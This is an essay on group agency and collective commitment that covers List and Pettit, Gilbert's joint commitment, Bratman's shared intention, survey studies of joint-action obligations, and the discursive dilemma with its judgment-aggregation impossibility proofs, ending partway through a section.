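# Group agency and collective commitments: can an organisation hold purposes that no member holds?

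## What does it mean to say that a group intends something or is committed to it?

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a company, court, church or state, to pursue goals as a single agent. Philosophers dispute whether any group has this capacity, but almost everyone takes it for granted in ordinary speech. Newspapers report what the government intends. Economists often model a firm as one actor with beliefs and preferences, and game theorists modelled states in the Cold War the same way. In law, companies can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

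One way to read the sentence "the company intends to close the plant" is as shorthand for what certain people in the company intend, perhaps the directors. In 1975 the British philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view of all such talk, which he called "plainly metaphorical". On his account, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them.

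Someone else might treat the sentence as a useful fiction. On this view, the company has no mind and so cannot intend anything, but workers, creditors and competitors predict its behaviour better if they treat it as though it had one. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) contrasts this view with realism about group agents, which holds that the sentence can be literally true. For realists, the company is an agent and can itself intend something, just as a homeowner can intend to sell a house. The best-known defenders of realism are the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011).

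The literal and shorthand readings can give different answers when members leave. Suppose the directors who voted for the closure all retire the following week, while the managers carry on with the preparations. If "the organisation intends the closure" was shorthand for what those directors intended, it is now false, unless it has come to stand for other people's intentions. Read literally, it can stay true throughout, because it was never about the directors' own intentions. Much of the argument about group agency is over whether such cases require the literal reading or just a more elaborate shorthand.

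### What counts as an agent

To say literally that a group intends something, we need an account of agency that does not assume only humans and animals have it. On List and Pettit's minimal account, an agent is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those representations to achieve its goals, adjusting its actions as circumstances change.

If having a goal were enough to make something an agent, too many things would count. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit (2023) observes in *Five elements of group agency* that it would be implausible to call the plant an agent, because it adjusts only to changes in the sun's angle. He contrasts it with an example from his book with List, a simple robot on a table top whose goal is to keep glasses, cups and bottles upright. Its receptors scan the objects continually. When a bottle falls over, the robot's internal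 state changes to register the bottle's position and size, and that state then controls the wheels, grips and levers that set the bottle upright. If the bottle is moved or replaced with a cup, the robot's movements change accordingly.

Odd lighting may cause the robot to misrepresent where an object is, or the robot may represent a glass at the table's edge correctly and still knock it to the floor. Neither failure disqualifies the robot, because the definition requires only that the system be reliable under normal conditions.

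It also leaves out consciousness, feelings and moral standing, which people often associate with agents. Even a thermostat might count as a trivial case, as List concedes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* without much concern. Because the account requires so little, it is easier to show that a company is an agent, but that conclusion means less than it first seems to, since it leaves open whether a company also has experiences or interests that matter morally.

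A group agent is a group organised so that it pursues goals across varied circumstances, guided by its own representations of those circumstances. Not every group of people who act together is a group agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain because none of them can manage the rescue alone. They have a shared intention, which means that they intend to do something together. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. One can only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have chosen. A company, by contrast, has standing goals and procedures for working out how to pursue them. There is therefore a fact, if a rough one, about what it would do if its main supplier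 went bankrupt, and that fact can stay the same when its staff change.

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A belief is any state that represents the environment and guides action accordingly, and a desire is any state that sets the system's goal. These states are electronic in the robot, but in a company they might be a board resolution, a budget and the readiness of managers to act on both.

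List defines a group agent as a group with attitudes of a certain kind, and then defines those attitudes as the ones that group agents have. He uses functionalism to answer the charge that this is circular. If attitudes are whatever plays the right role, one can avoid the circularity by looking for the role first.

According to interpretivism, a system has beliefs and aims if its behaviour is best explained by ascribing them. Daniel Dennett called this approach "the intentional stance", and Deborah Tollefsen has applied it to organisations. A stampede does not qualify, because it is best explained by frightened individuals getting in one another's way. List adds that the burden of proof is different for groups. We presume that a human being is an agent and give up that presumption only in the face of persistent, global irrationality, whereas anyone who claims that a group is an agent has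 to make the case. If a group's behaviour shows no systematic pattern of belief and desire, it is better described as not being an agent than as being an irrational one.

Realists generally accept that a group's attitudes supervene on its members, meaning that the group's attitudes cannot differ without some difference in the members and their relations. They therefore do not need to posit a group mind that exists independently of the members. A picture of a face on a screen depends on its pixels in the same way. The picture cannot change unless some pixel does, although no single pixel shows a face. Supervenience leaves open how closely the group's view on a question follows the members' views on that same question. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that knowing what each member thinks about one proposition does not in general tell us how the group judges it. On their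 account, the dependence is "set-wise": the group's judgments on a whole set of connected propositions depend on the members' judgments on that set.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

Much of what people say about the opinions of groups is not about group agents. List sorts collective attitudes into aggregate, common and corporate, and complains that everyday talk and social science confuse them.

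An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, which someone produces by applying a rule or a statistic. "Teenagers like this app" and "the markets expect the share price to fall" both report aggregate attitudes. The summary depends on the rule, since a majority count and an average can give different results from the same people. For this reason, the political scientist William Riker denied that there is any "will of the people" apart from a voting procedure.

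Prices can do the summarising too. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, traders buy and sell a bet that pays one dollar if the Democratic candidate wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives that outcome a probability of *x* expects the bet to return

*x* × $1 + (1 − *x*) × $0 = $*x*,

so a trader who puts the probability at 0.6, and who is indifferent to risk, will pay up to 60 cents. List reads the market price as the market's aggregate degree of belief.

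Attitudes that no member holds are therefore easy to generate. If one person puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and another at 0.8, their average is 0.6, which neither of them believes. This does not show that the pair has a mind of its own. The average is an observer's construct, and it guides action only if somebody chooses to act on it.

An attitude is common when every member holds it, every member believes that every other member holds it, every member believes that every other member believes this, and so on. Money depends on such attitudes, since a banknote loses its value once people stop believing that others will accept it. The higher levels of belief can matter a lot. List borrows a puzzle from computer science in which two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. If the first general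 sends a plan, he cannot know that it arrived, and if the second sends back a confirmation, he cannot know that the confirmation arrived. However many messages get through, the general who sent the last one doesn't know whether the other received it, so neither will attack. They lack a common belief, even though both may want to fight and both may know the plan.

The dispute about realism concerns corporate attitudes. A corporate attitude is a belief, aim or intention that an organised group holds as an agent and that guides what the group does. List's candidates for groups with such attitudes include the United States Supreme Court, commercial companies, universities and states. The people in Times Square at noon cannot have a corporate attitude, although they can have aggregate attitudes. A group's members need not share its corporate attitudes or even know of them. A state may act, through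 its intelligence services, on beliefs that most of its citizens have never considered.

"The company intends to close the plant" could mean any of three things. Most of the directors might favour closure, or all of them might favour it and each know that the others do. Or the company might have settled on closure, so that its finance department stops budgeting for repairs and its lawyers start drafting notices. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. For example, a poll could show that a large majority of directors oppose closure even while the company is preparing the notices.

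### Three senses of commitment

"Commitment" is at least as ambiguous as "intention". In its weakest sense it means a stable intention, one the agent no longer treats as an open question. A board that resolves in a closed meeting to shut the plant has committed the company in this sense. If the board quietly reverses its decision a month later, it may have been indecisive, but it has not wronged anyone by changing its mind.

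Commitment can also mean an obligation owed to someone. If the company had promised its workforce to keep the plant open for five years, the workers could demand that it do so and complain if it did not. This sense of the word is normative because it concerns what one party may claim from another. Margaret Gilbert's notion of joint commitment, which two or more people create together and none can cancel alone, is also normative. Pettit points out that this is the sense in which Gilbert and Michael Bratman disagree about whether acting together requires commitment.

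Pettit himself usually uses "commit" in a different sense, taken from game theory, in which to commit is to stake something on one's word and stand to lose it if caught out. A speaker who merely reports his intentions risks little, because he can later say that he misread his own mind or changed it. His words become more credible when he gives up such excuses in advance or puts money on the outcome.

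An organisation can easily be committed in one of these three senses without being committed in all of them. The board that decides in secret has a stable intention, but it owes nobody the closure and has staked nothing. If the company bets a rival a million pounds that it will leave the region within a year, it has a stake, and it will owe the money if it stays, but it does not owe the rival its departure. A company that promises to keep the plant open while planning to close it has an obligation, and probably a reputation at risk, but does not intend to do what it promised. An argument that organisations can commit themselves in one sense may therefore fail to show that they can do so in the others. For example, showing that a company has a reason to keep its word does not show that it owes anything to anyone.

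### A purpose that no member holds

The claim that an organisation can have a purpose no member holds is similarly ambiguous. It has a weak, a middle and a strong reading, though these are not established terms in the literature.

On the weak reading, no member has the purpose as a personal aim, though members serve it in their roles. The accountant who estimates the cost of the closure only wants to do her job well. The plant manager regrets the closure but drafts the timetable for it. This must happen every day, and philosophers who follow Quinton can accept it, since they can say that the company's purpose consists in what its staff are prepared to do at work.

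On the middle reading, which is more demanding, every member would reject the purpose if asked. For example, each director would say that the plant should stay open, yet the company is set on closing it. An ordinary voting procedure might produce this result, without any mistake or conspiracy, through what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma, the conflict between following the majority on every proposition and keeping the group's judgments consistent.

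Universal rejection does not, however, show that a group has a purpose. Psychologists have found that students believe their fellow students are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, and the drinking may persist although many participants dislike it. List describes unpopular regimes that survive because each citizen wrongly supposes that the others support them. In such cases, people's mistaken beliefs about one another can produce a result that nobody wants, even if no agent with goals and representations is adjusting its behaviour to bring it about. The middle reading requires both universal rejection and such an agent.

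On the strong reading, the purpose cannot be stated in terms of members' attitudes at all. This differs in kind from the middle reading, because every member might share a purpose that cannot be stated in those terms. The strong reading also does not follow from set-wise dependence. If a board adopts a conclusion because its members voted for the premises, perhaps nobody believes the conclusion, but one can still describe how the company reached it by listing the votes and the rule for combining them.

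Functionalism offers better support. Very different arrangements of people could play the role of an intention to close a plant, much as different patterns of neurons might realise the same thought, a comparison between groups and brains that List draws explicitly. This suggests that no formula about members' attitudes will define, in general, what it is for a company to intend something. It is less clear whether one could give such a formula for a particular company on a particular day. An argument for group agency may therefore establish the weak reading without supporting the strong one.

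### Persona ficta

The vocabulary for this dispute is medieval. Historians usually trace the idea of the corporate person to Innocent IV, a canon lawyer and pope who died in 1254 and who described a corporate body as a *persona ficta*. The verb behind *ficta* can mean either to feign or to fashion, so the phrase can be translated as a "fictional" person, which lawyers pretend exists, or an "artificial" person, which people have made and which may be as real as a bridge. Pettit notes that medieval thinkers were chiefly interested in how a guild, a town or a monastic order functioned in law. Legal usage has kept the word "artificial". Kurki's *Legal Personhood* gives the two classical categories as natural persons, meaning human beings, and artificial persons, meaning corporations. That usage does not decide between the translations, since a legislature can give a body the power to own property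 and to sue without giving it any intentions.

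## What do people share when they intend or commit to something together?

Most philosophers who write about shared intention start with a small case, such as two people out for a walk, because guilds and companies are complicated. Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, found a precedent in the sociologist Georg Simmel, who put a momentary walk and a medieval guild on a single scale of social groups. If a walk already contains whatever makes several people a "we", that feature should be easier to find there than in a company.

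People can do the same thing side by side without sharing an intention. When a storm breaks and everyone runs for the same shelter, each person intends only to get himself out of the rain. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) reports the psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that chimpanzees hunt in much this way. They coordinate their positions as they chase a monkey, but each wants to catch it for himself, and after the kill each tries to grab the whole carcass. People who hunt an antelope together have a common goal and know that they have it. Philosophers disagree about what exactly the human hunters have that the chimpanzees lack.

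### Intentions in individual minds

John Searle argued in a 1990 paper that each participant has a special kind of intention, a "we-intention". Its content is that we are doing something, and Searle denied that it could be reduced to what I intend plus what I believe about you. He also thought that a we-intention exists entirely in one person's head, so that even a brain in a vat could have one. In his example, a man sees a stranger pushing a stalled car and starts pushing too, without a word. The helper intends his own pushing only as part of what the two of them are doing. If he were hallucinating the stranger, he would still have the we-intention, but he would be wrong to think that he was acting with someone else.

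Searle's account doesn't require a group mind, but he says little about how the driver and the helper must be related. The helper might think they are trying to start the engine while the driver wants to roll the car into a ditch. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) objects that we-intentions "in the heads of each" leave out the practical connections between the participants.

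Michael Bratman's own account tries to supply those connections using only ordinary intentions. He thinks of an intention as part of a plan. It settles what I will do, it has to be consistent with my other plans, and it requires me to find means. Two neighbours share an intention to paint a house if their individual plans fit together in the following way:

- Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
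- Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention, and by way of detailed plans that mesh.
- Each adjusts to what the other does, and each would give up the intention if the other did.
- All this is common knowledge between them.

In another of Bratman's examples, a gangster intends that you and he go to New York together, and plans to do so by locking you in the boot of his car. The second condition excludes this case. It does not require the neighbours to have agreed on a colour yet, but if one of them is determined to paint the house red whatever the other wants, he does not intend that their plans mesh.

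Bratman claims only that such conditions are sufficient for acting together, so people may also act together without meeting them. But when the conditions hold, each participant intends the joint action, so his account does little to show how a group could hold a purpose that no participant holds.

### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert argues that personal goals are never enough to put people on a walk together, however much they know about one another's goals. In Gilbert's example, Jack Smith starts walking beside Sue Jones on a road, and each would like this to continue. If each wrongly thinks the other would prefer to be alone, they are not on a walk together. Even if they had told each other their goals, this would not give Sue the right to rebuke Jack for drawing ahead, though she might think him foolish for spoiling something he wants. If they were on a walk together, she could impatiently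 tell him to slow down, and both would understand that she had the right to do so.

Gilbert tests any analysis of walking together by whether it accounts for this right to rebuke. She does not think morality or prudence can supply the right. Jack might believe he has a moral duty to keep Sue company because it would make both of them happier, but he could want the same thing without believing this. Prudence gives him a reason to slow down, but acting against his own interests would not in itself wrong Sue.

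The missing element is a joint commitment. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) says that Jack and Sue create one when he asks whether he may join her and she says that she would like some company. In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and it is common knowledge that they have all done so. They become committed at the same time, only once everyone has expressed this readiness, whereas in an exchange of promises each speaker binds himself separately.

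People jointly committed to a goal must pursue it "as a body", meaning that their combined actions should resemble, as far as possible, those of one agent with that goal. If two people are giving a room a single coat of paint and one has finished a wall, the other should not paint it again.

Since the parties created the commitment together, none of them can cancel it alone. Gilbert imagines Marta and José walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. People can build exceptions into their understanding of what they are doing. If Patty and Fred understand that they are walking up Fifth Avenue for as long as it suits them both, either can stop at will. There may also be times when José ought to leave without Marta's agreement, all things considered. He would then be justified in breaking the commitment, but leaving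 would not end it.

If José stops, Marta can demand that he walk on and rebuke him for stopping, which a bystander doesn't obviously have the standing to do. For Gilbert, to say that Marta has this standing is to say that José owes it to her to keep walking. Gilbert explains the standing by developing Joel Feinberg's suggestion that to demand something with standing is to demand it as one's own. Marta co-authored the commitment that settled what José ought to do, and in that sense she can demand his walking on as her own. Gilbert's explanation depends heavily on this step, but it is less obvious why a co-author should be owed compliance with a decision than why she should have a say in changing it.

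Having this standing does not mean that Marta would be justified in using it. José might be ill, in which case it would be kinder to ask what is wrong. According to Gilbert, his obligation is not a moral one either. People who jointly commit to a crime have the standing to demand that their accomplices carry on, though they should not make such demands and their accomplices should not obey.

On Gilbert's account, people can also share a goal that none of them wants to reach. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they will both give up, while José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert maintains that they still have the collective goal of getting there, because their joint commitment constitutes that goal, rather than their personal goals.

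### Believing together what nobody believes

In work from the late 1980s, Gilbert applied the same idea to belief. Her example is a group that meets regularly to discuss poetry. Someone reads out a poem, people suggest interpretations, and others raise objections. Eventually only one interpretation remains, and nobody is arguing against it. Someone then reads the poem aloud again, with the stresses that this interpretation calls for. Gilbert thinks the group now believes that the interpretation is correct.

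A group may settle on an interpretation of a poem that no member believes. One member might have proposed it just to get the discussion going, while the rest kept quiet out of politeness or because it was late. But by openly letting it stand as the group's view, they have jointly committed themselves to believing it as a body. If a member later says flatly that the poem means something else, the others can object that this isn't what "we" thought. She can avoid the rebuke by saying she is speaking for herself.

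Some philosophers reply that the group's view is not a belief. K. Brad Wray argued in 2001 that it is acceptance, which means adopting a claim as a basis for reasoning or action for some purpose. During a trial, a barrister can accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. People can decide to accept a claim but can't normally decide to believe one. Wray held that groups adopt their views in light of their goals, which is characteristic of acceptance.

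Gilbert replied a year later that her critics had listed the features of belief by looking only at individuals. People ascribe beliefs to groups all the time, so a general account of belief should consider groups before deciding which features are essential. This is a fair point about method, but it does not show that the poetry group believes anything. If a belief is a state that represents the world and guides action, as functionalists hold, then whether a group's view counts as a belief depends a lot on how much it guides what the group does. The poetry group's view affects how someone reads a poem aloud and what members can say without being rebuked, whereas a company's view that demand will fall can shape its hiring and investment for years. Calling either view acceptance rather than belief would not remove the commitment. The poetry group's members, for example, could still owe it to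 one another to uphold their interpretation.

### Does a shared intention create obligations?

Bratman agrees that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but he thinks these usually have familiar moral sources. If I have led you to rely on my help with the house, I should not abandon you partway through the job. Recognising this may also help us both keep our intentions. But Bratman objects to making such obligations part of what a shared intention is. Marta and José each intend that they should not reach the bank, so their intentions would explain why the walk broke down. He therefore denies that they share the kind of intention that explains coordinated action, even if their agreement created obligations.

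Gilbert argues that a collective goal can motivate people by itself. "We are storming the Bastille" explains why I am rushing forward, even if I have no personal wish to take the fortress. I know that I can't cancel the goal alone and that the others could rebuke me for hanging back. Bratman can reply that the goal motivates me only if recognising the obligation leads me to form an intention. This seems to me a stronger account of why I act, but it doesn't tell us whether the obligation exists.

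Both sides have relied on examples to address that question. Bratman imagines two people who spot each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and chat as they walk until one leaves at 59th. He finds it strained to say that either was obliged not to leave without permission. Gilbert imagines that Heinrich is out walking with Andrea when he claps his hand to his brow, says "Oh no!" and hurries away. Gilbert thinks Andrea would see that the way he left involved a mistake.

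*Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2019) reported six studies of what people think about joint action, with about 900 American adults recruited online. In one study, 153 people read about a driver, Will, whose car had broken down, and a passer-by, Alexander. Alexander either walked past, helped to push for a few seconds, or offered to help and pushed for many minutes. People rated his obligation to tell Will that he was walking off, from 0 (no obligation) to 6 (total obligation), and the median ratings were 0, 4 and 3.5 respectively. Their views on whether he had a duty to help at all did not differ significantly between the three versions, which suggests that the duty to give notice came from the pushing.

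Gomez-Lavin and Rachar found much weaker support for a right to rebuke. In their version of the Fifth Avenue walk, the median rating of the right to "call out" the person who left was 0 when the two happened to walk side by side and 1 when they chatted. Another study compared two people grabbing cash that was spraying from a faulty machine with two thieves breaking into one. The median rating of the obligation to give notice was 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. This fits Gilbert's claim that accomplices have obligations to each other, but the two stories also differ in how wrong people judged the actions to be.

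On Gilbert's account, a person needs the others' agreement to leave, so a duty to give notice is not enough. In *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) used four versions of the walk to ask 214 people whether the person who left had to seek permission. The median answer was 0 when the two walked separately, 0 when they chatted, 1 when they also laughed and kept pace, and 3 when they had exchanged promises. In a follow-up with 192 people, the median was 5 for a duty to notify and 1 for a duty to seek permission. They concluded that the need for permission comes from promising, not from acting together.

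Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, criticised the wording of the questions, which were whether a walker "should" give notice and whether he "has to" seek permission. We should do many things that we don't have to do. Perhaps people should vote in local elections, for example, but they don't have to. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in *Response to Löhr*, defended their position with further experiments. The wording may still explain part of the original gap between 5 and 1.

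Michael and Butterfill, in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested a different part of Gilbert's view, using her own examples in three preregistered experiments with 92, 91 and 63 people. In the first, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way, a friend asks how far they are going, and Olive says, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." In one version nothing has gone wrong. In another, both have secretly decided to stop halfway. In a third, they never had a joint plan and simply met on the path. The second experiment changed Olive's answer to "We will walk to the top of the hill", and the third was about a five-set tennis match that both players had secretly decided to cut short. Participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that the statement was accurate and that the pair had a commitment. The mean ratings were:

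| Experiment and question | Plan intact | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": accurate? | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hill, "our intention": committed? | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will": accurate? | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": committed? | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: accurate? | 3.88 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Tennis: committed? | 3.70 | 2.83 | not tested |

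If nobody can cancel a joint commitment by privately changing their mind, the second column should resemble the first. In the hill case, it is much closer to the third. The accuracy ratings there are hard to interpret, because Olive no longer means to reach the top, so her answer sounds like a lie, and because "We will walk to the top" is also a prediction, presumably a false one. These problems are less serious for the tennis players' statement, "We are playing a 5-set match", and the difference in accuracy ratings in that case was not statistically significant. But the ratings of commitment fell in all three experiments, which is harder for Gilbert to explain.

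Michael and Butterfill also asked whether the pair had an obligation to finish, and found no significant difference between versions in any experiment. They suspect that "obligation" is too strong a word for a casual hike. They point out that in the stories they used, both parties had changed their minds, so Gilbert could still be right that one party cannot cancel a commitment alone. They also note that the 2019 studies can't show whether her view or Bratman's is right, since he also expects obligations to accompany most joint action.

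Together, these surveys suggest that most people think a participant should not leave without telling the others, but far fewer think a participant needs their permission. This is some evidence against Gilbert's description of how people ordinarily think about casual joint action. We can learn less from it about groups whose members have made explicit promises to one another, as many members of organisations have.

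### Thinking as a member of a group

Raimo Tuomela starts from the group and works down to its members. In his chapter of *Social Ontology, Normativity and Law* (edited by Garcia-Godinez, Mellin and Tuomela, 2020), he distinguishes two ways of thinking and acting. Someone in the "I-mode" acts as a private person, perhaps out of concern for a group he belongs to. Someone in the "we-mode" acts fully as a member. This requires that the members take the group's goals and beliefs as their reason for acting, that each achieves the goal only if all do, and that they are collectively committed to what they have accepted.

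Suppose John and Tom are painting a house. Tuomela says they have a joint intention to paint it, and each man has a "slice" of that intention, called a we-intention. John intends to do his part, perhaps painting the front, because he and Tom jointly intend to paint the whole house. Searle also uses the word "we-intention", but what he describes could exist in a single mind with no partner, whereas John's we-intention depends on an intention that he and Tom have together. The commitment in Tuomela's account resembles Gilbert's in that a member should not ordinarily give it up without the others' consent.

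Tuomela argues that people choose differently in the we-mode than they do as individuals. Suppose two players must each choose High or Low without talking. Each gets £10 if both choose High, £1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who asks "What should I do?" has reason to choose High only if he expects the other to choose High, and the other is in the same position. If he thinks the other will choose Low, he should choose Low too. A player who asks "What should we do?" can see at once that the answer is High. Tuomela thinks that even members who want the best for their group can fail to settle on the best choice if they choose as individuals.

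Tuomela thinks even a few people who briefly carry a table together can be a group agent, if they do it in the we-mode. Pettit disagrees. In his view, the rescuers on the beach act jointly without forming a group agent. It is obvious to all of them that they want to save the child and plan to form a chain, and that enough others will join anyone who starts. These conditions for acting jointly are close to Bratman's. If the rescuers have also expressed their readiness to one another, Gilbert could add that a man who let go of the next person's hand would owe the others an explanation.

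Yet the rescuers are not a group agent, because they lack what Pettit describes as a plan for making plans. If the current shifts and the chain no longer works, they may follow someone's suggestion, but they may also argue or go home. They could begin to fill this gap through what Gilbert calls the non-basic case of joint commitment, in which people openly agree to be bound by the decisions of one of them. If they all accepted that the lifeguard would decide, she could commit them to a new plan that some had not thought of and others disliked.

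## How can a voting procedure give a group a judgment that no member holds?

If the rescuers leave the decision to the lifeguard, at least she believes in the plan. But a group that votes can reach a judgment that none of its members believes, even if all of them reasoned well and voted honestly. The modern study of how this happens began with courts that have several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that a court will decide consistently from case to case if each of its judges does. But they thought that judges who were each coherent could still produce an incoherent body of law, because the court's coherence also depends on how far its judges agree about what coherence requires.

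Sager and Kornhauser (1993), in *The One and the Many*, described three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it, and not otherwise. The judges reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
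| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to his or her own findings. The defendant wins by two votes to one if they vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach separately and then apply the law to the results. Kornhauser named this kind of conflict the doctrinal paradox in 1992, though Vacca had published a similar example in 1921, according to List (2009) in *The theory of judgment aggregation*.

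The conflict arises because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 belongs to both pairs. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the law requires a retrial if the first court heard inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore support a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

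### From courts to other groups

Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that takes a view on connected questions can run into this problem, with or without legal doctrine. If *p* and *q* are any two claims that do not bear on each other, a majority may accept *p* and a majority may accept *q* while a majority rejects "*p* and *q*". The group then faces the discursive dilemma, in which it can either follow the majority on every question and contradict itself, or stay consistent and overrule the majority on at least one question.

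Majority voting produces consistent group judgments when the group faces a single yes-or-no question or several unrelated ones. According to List, it can produce inconsistent judgments when the possible answers include three or more claims that cannot all be true, but that would be consistent if any one were dropped. In the court, the three claims are that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable.

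Groups outside the courts can also face this problem, even though most of them don't agree on their reasons. A club's members, for example, may vote for a new roof for many different reasons and never vote on the reasons themselves. The problem can still arise because a group's earlier decisions constrain its later ones. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Different people may have made up the majorities in January and June, and a third majority may now oppose the cuts that those two decisions require.

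### The pay sacrifice

In the contract case the court may find the defendant liable, but Judge 3 believes that too. For a judgment that no member holds, we need a slightly larger example, which List and Pettit both use. The employees of a company they own themselves are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They have agreed that they should do this if three things are true: the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and they can each bear the loss of pay. After discussing it, three employees think as follows:

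| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A is against the sacrifice because she thinks the guard won't work. B thinks there is little to guard against, and C thinks the loss would be too great. If they vote on the proposal itself, it fails three to none. But suppose a chairperson asks for a show of hands on each of the three issues and then draws the conclusion from the results. Each passes two to one, so the company adopts the sacrifice even though every member rejects it.

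The example needs three premises to produce a conclusion that no member holds. If a group accepts two premises by majority vote, the two majorities must overlap, so at least one person accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion. With three premises, every member can be in the minority on one of them and so reject the conclusion. The more separate conditions a group attaches to a decision, the more ways this can happen.

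The chairperson's procedure also makes the result less strange than it looks in the table. She never asks who favours the sacrifice, so the employees might not discover that they all oppose it. Each knows only that they lost one vote and won two.

### Why no similar rule avoids the problem

Perhaps majority voting is just a poor way to combine judgments, and a cleverer rule would do better. List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules fails in the same way. They consider a group that must judge at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and its negation, "not both". A rule takes the judgments of all the members and produces judgments for the group. They assume that each member's judgments meet three standards of rationality, and they ask for a rule that always gives the group judgments that meet them too:

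- The judgments are complete, so that for every proposition at issue they include either that proposition or its negation.
- They are consistent, so that they never include both.
- They are deductively closed, so that they include every proposition at issue that follows from the others they include.

The rule itself must satisfy three more conditions. The first, universal domain, requires it to produce a result for every possible combination of rational judgments among the members. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap judgments, so nobody's opinion carries special weight. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on what the members think about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. For example, if two votes out of three are enough to accept *p*, they must also be enough to accept "*p* and *q*". List and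 Pettit regard the first two conditions as hard to dispute and admit that systematicity is more controversial.

Their theorem is that no rule can satisfy these three conditions and always produce complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments for the group. For three voters the proof is short. Suppose they judge as the three judges did:

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
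| Voter 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Universal domain requires the rule to handle this case. Systematicity requires it to give the same verdict on any two propositions with the same supporters. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who those supporters are, so only their number can count. Since *p*, *q* and "not both" have two supporters each, the group must accept all three or reject all three.

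Suppose the group accepts *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*". Deductive closure then requires it to accept "*p* and *q*", which contradicts the third proposition, so its judgments are inconsistent.

Suppose instead that the group rejects all three. Because it rejects "not both", it must accept "*p* and *q*" to be complete. But *p* follows from "*p* and *q*", so deductive closure requires the group to accept *p*, which it has rejected. The rule therefore fails in both cases.

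The proof does not assume that the group decides by majority. If acceptance required unanimity, the group would reject all three propositions, and if one member's support were enough, it would accept all three. The proof extends to larger groups with an odd number of members by adding members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both *p* and *q* and the other rejects both, so each pair adds one supporter for *p*, one for *q* and one for "not both". When the number of members is even, half can accept "*p* and *q*" while the other half reject it, and the group must then accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

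Later work showed that this result depends less on anonymity than it might seem. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005, published in 2007) dropped that condition. For a broad class of connected questions, the only rules left make the group either copy one fixed member on everything or always adopt the opposite of that member's view. The paper's second theorem allows a group to use different rules for different propositions, as long as its judgment on each depends only on what members think about that one. It also adds a unanimity principle, which requires the group to accept whatever every member accepts. If the questions are closely enough connected, only dictatorship satisfies these conditions.

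Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting follows from this second theorem, at least for rankings without ties. It concerns rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship always produces a coherent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options solely by how individuals rank those two. Dietrich and List treat a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "*x* is better than *y*". The judgments that *x* is better than *y*, *y* better than *z*, and *z* better than *x* cannot all be true, although any two of them can. Yet a majority can support each one, as Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century.

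The employees break the unanimity principle if they accept the sacrifice, since all of them accept that they should not make it. Any group that holds a judgment that every member rejects must break this principle. The second theorem does not apply to the employees, because the propositions they vote on are too loosely connected. List describes a result by Philippe Mongin that is closer to their situation. Mongin kept the unanimity principle. He also required the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments about that proposition, but he applied this requirement only to the simplest propositions, those that contain no "and", "or" or "if". For certain sets of questions, the only rules left were again dictatorships. So a group that votes separately on its basic premises cannot always guarantee that it won't overrule all its members at once.

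### The ways out, and their costs

Courts, committees and companies do reach consistent judgments most of the time. List and Pettit conclude that these groups must be giving up at least one of the conditions, or accepting less than full rationality.

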